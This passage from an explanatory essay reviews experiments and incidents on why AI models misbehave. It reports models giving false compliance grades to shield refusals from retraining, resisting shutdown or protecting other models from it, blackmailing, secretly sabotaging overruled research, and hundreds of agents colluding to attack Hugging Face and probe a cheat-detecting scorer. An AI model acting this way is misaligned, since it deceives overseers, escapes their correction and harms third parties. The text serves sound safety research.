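A more direct way to test a motive is to change what the act would bring about. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the blackmail study, after noticing that Claude models sometimes gave other models false grades.

One experiment used 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. Some of the operators wanted help with experiments meant to distress AI systems, and others wanted help with political surveillance. A second model had to judge whether the first had complied, and the correct answer was always no. The standard prompt added that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train such behaviour out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview falsely reported compliance in 85.6 percent of its answers, and Claude Opus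 4.8 did so in 74.4 percent.

The models may have wanted to protect the refusals, or they may have been confused about what "compliant" meant. The researchers reversed one sentence so that the label "compliant" would count against the behaviour. This gave a model that wanted to protect refusals a reason to label them honestly, while a confused model should have kept making the same mistake. False labels fell to 16.7 percent for Mythos Preview and 3.3 percent for Opus 4.8. Since nothing else had changed, the label's consequence must have caused most of the false labels.

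The stated consequence did not cause all of the false labels, since Mythos Preview still gave the false label 27.8 percent of the time with no consequence stated. In the cases of this kind that the researchers read, models tended to argue that someone who refuses a bad order is complying with a higher rule. A stricter definition of compliance ruled out that argument, and Mythos Preview's false labels in the standard version fell from 85.6 to 6.7 percent. The model mostly stopped giving a usable label, usually because it refused to give one. The motive was presumably still there, but it now led to an open refusal, which Anthropic permits.

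The researchers also offered a third label, for declining to answer, under the original definition. Most Claude models usually chose it, but Opus 4.8 still gave the false label 16.7 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 26.7 percent. When the consequence was reversed, no Claude model gave the false label more than 3.3 percent of the time. Because these models could easily and honestly have declined to answer, the lack of an honest option can't explain their false labels.

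This looks more like a standing goal than the blackmail did, because the prompt mentioned a consequence but never told the model to care about it. The exact goal is less clear. In some of their written reasoning, the models objected to a change in their own future versions, and in some they objected to making any AI more obedient to harmful requests. The reversal can't separate these aims, because both would lead a model to choose the same label. Telling a Claude model that the labels would train another company's system might separate them. The experiment also can't show that Claude models are worse than others in this respect, because the researchers picked transcripts about things that Claude models tend to care about. GPT-5.5 gave the false label in 11.1 percent of standard cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1 percent.

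The other case studies in the follow-up don't isolate a cause as clearly. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on research that would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. According to the background material, Gemini had already objected and its managers had overruled it. Gemini interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In 12 of the runs, it wrote that the situation might be a test. It hid its interference in seven of those and in four of the other eight, so the suspicion made no obvious difference, although 20 runs are too few to be sure.

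In another scenario, a company founder asked GPT-5.5 to help him mislead his investors. It helped him in some runs, refused in others, and warned the investors against his wishes in others. "It wants to please its user" and "it wants to stop fraud" each fit some of the runs. Explaining any one run would require identifying what led the model to act as it did, such as the strength of the evidence it had come across.

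A model's situation also includes whether it thinks it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in the original blackmail scenario, but did blackmail about 7 percent of the time when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. So the zero rate did not show that the model had no motive for blackmail, or that its scruples would always prevent it.

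### The shutdown dispute

A similar argument arose over models that avoid being switched off. According to BlueDot, the research group Palisade reported in September 2025 that several leading models sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. Partway through answering a series of questions, the models were shown a notice that asking for the next question would trigger a script to shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

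Researchers at Google DeepMind examined the same set-up in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main job. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

Palisade accepted that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, rather than a general will to survive. But they thought nobody should be satisfied with the current understanding of what motivates models or how training shapes those motivations.

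The two sides still disagree about what the clearer instruction shows. If the original prompt was ambiguous, the models may just have misunderstood which instruction took priority. Critics of that reading point out that the prompt was not very ambiguous. They suggest that the models saw a reason to avoid shutdown and stopped resisting only when an explicit order outweighed that reason. Like the robot that has to fetch the coffee, a model with any task has some reason to stay on until it has finished, so the models need not have valued existence for its own sake.

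The formula for the margin shows why resistance vanishing after a clear instruction doesn't decide between these accounts. Suppose a model resists in 90 percent of runs, which is a margin of about 2.2, and a clear instruction lowers the margin by 7.5. That is roughly the size of the shift towards refusal that Jaipersaud and Creager found when they put bare conflicts into stories. The model will now resist in about 0.5 percent of runs, so a researcher who runs the test 100 times has a 60 percent chance of seeing no resistance, even though the model's drive to finish the task could be exactly as strong as before.

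A sentence in the prompt is enough to stop the resistance, which is good news for anyone who wants to use the model safely. This also rules out any motive strong enough to override a clear order, though weaker motives could still explain the resistance.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models are evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some systems may resist from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe. A drive to finish a set of questions gives little support to the stronger claim unless the drive would persist when the stakes were much higher and the orders clearer.

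Self-preservation explains a model's behavior even less well when the model protects somebody else. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to prevent the shutdown of other models. The researchers suggested that the models were copying how humans protect one another, had a general aversion to harming other agents, or perhaps felt something like solidarity among AIs. Experiments could distinguish the last two explanations by threatening something other than an AI, such as a person. A model with a general aversion to harm should protect the person too, while solidarity among AIs would give it no reason to.

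### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The first explanation, given in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, was that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions instead of solving the tasks.

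OpenAI then let three outsiders work on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and the third was Redwood Research's chief scientist. They judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked.

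The best evidence for this is that the agents could already produce the answers without solving the tasks. They had worked out how within hours of making contact, more than a day before the attack. Many had also concluded that their own task was impossible to solve as intended, which the test's creators estimate is true of 30 to 40 percent of the tasks. But the agents believed that the scorer would read a record of their work and fail any agent that had got the answer in the wrong way. They therefore had little reason to steal the answers, but may well have wanted to know how the scorer detected cheating.

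The belief was false because OpenAI's scorer did not read the records. The agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they had, and an observer who knew only that they wanted to pass would have expected them to do that. As with Louis XIV, the explanation has to include the agents' mistake as well as their goal.

The investigators also used an AI model to classify the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have more than one motive.

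| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared resources or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent, or a share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the program that their task was about | 25 |
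| To help other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have had both of the first two motives, so we can't tell from these counts which one was decisive. Asked for each agent's main motive, the model picked the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues add that the two were often hard to tell apart, and that many of the second group may have wanted the records for something other than finding a solution. The first explanation therefore had some basis, but it probably named the lesser motive.

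One agent's later conduct also suggests that it wanted access to Hugging Face's systems as a means to an end. It had been coordinating much of the work on deceiving the scorer, and hoped that those systems might be connected to the test. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. The general decline in activity is weaker evidence, because many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, probably for some outside reason.

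However, wanting to pass the test does not explain everything the agents did. Some risked their own chances by running experiments to give the others information about the scorer. They often described this as helping their peers or the collective. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have been following a habit, or treating other agents' requests as instructions. The investigators' remit did not include finding out why the agents did this.

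Ignorance of the rules is also an implausible explanation. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, and some questioned whether they were ethical. One declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access. But these doubts rarely changed the agents' behavior, and the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

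### How far to trust the account of their motives

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they had no time to check the table of motives carefully. They had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied heavily on the model GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the motives look better than they were. They also could not rule out that the model had lied to them. Model-assisted searches can miss whole incidents too. When Anthropic used an AI agent to search for break-ins by its own models, it overlooked a set of transcripts and later found a fourth incident among them.

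About 7 percent of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had disguised. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler cases. This weakens the account of the agents' motives less than it otherwise would, because that account rests mostly on their written reasoning, which they showed no sign of trying to alter. Written reasoning can still leave out what drives a model, as it did with the biased medical models.

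OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One noted gap concerns how OpenAI trained and used the unreleased model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents.

The investigators could not run that model either, so they could review what the agents had written and done but could not change the situation to see whether the agents would act the same way. Their investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse.

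METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to record such incidents and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. These investigations would focus on what motivated the agents and where those motives came from. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models in similar situations, search the training data for similar behaviour, and retrain models without parts of that data to see what changes.

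### Which changes would separate a standing goal from an effect of the prompt

A goal that comes from the prompt is still a goal, and it can be a good explanation of what a model did. But unlike a standing goal, it gives no reason to expect the same behaviour under a different prompt. The table lists changes that would help to tell the two kinds of goal apart.

| Harmful act | Change to make | If the motive came from the prompt | If the model has a standing goal |
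|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail to prevent replacement | Say that the successor will pursue the same assigned goal | The blackmail stops | A model that wants to stay in use carries on |
| Resisting shutdown | Announce the shutdown once the task is finished | The model complies | A model that wants to keep running still resists |
| False grades | Give the model other jobs that affect how developers train AI | It is honest except in prompts like the original | It bends its work wherever this would protect refusals |
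| Attack on Hugging Face | Tell the agents exactly how the scorer works | They have little reason to attack | Agents that want access for its own sake attack anyway |
| Helping other agents | Remove the requests and assignments | The help stops | Agents that care about their peers offer help unasked |

Researchers should make these changes one at a time. If they clarify the instructions and remove the threat together, they can't tell which mattered. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies the features of a scenario separately to see when agents scheme on their own and when they can scheme with guidance. It also checks whether agents that reason about scheming go on to scheme, and whether others scheme without such reasoning.

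The changes also must not stop the model from acting on the goal, if it has one. An explicit order not to resist shutdown might suppress a weak standing goal in every run, as in the calculation above. Announcing the shutdown after the task is over avoids this, because it removes the motive to finish the task without giving the model a new reason to comply.

A lasting goal may do harm only in particular situations. Suppose the agents had a lasting wish for high scores, which training could easily have produced. They would have no reason to attack anyone while their tasks were solvable, so an experiment with solvable tasks would make the attack look like an effect of the situation. A better experiment would give the same model impossible tasks of very different kinds, such as proving a false theorem or summarizing a missing document, and tell it in half of the runs that nobody will record the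 score. If the model cheats at all of the tasks when the score counts and is honest when it doesn't, it probably does have a lasting wish for high scores. If it cheats only in security tests, where breaking into things is part of the job, the test is more likely to explain the cheating.
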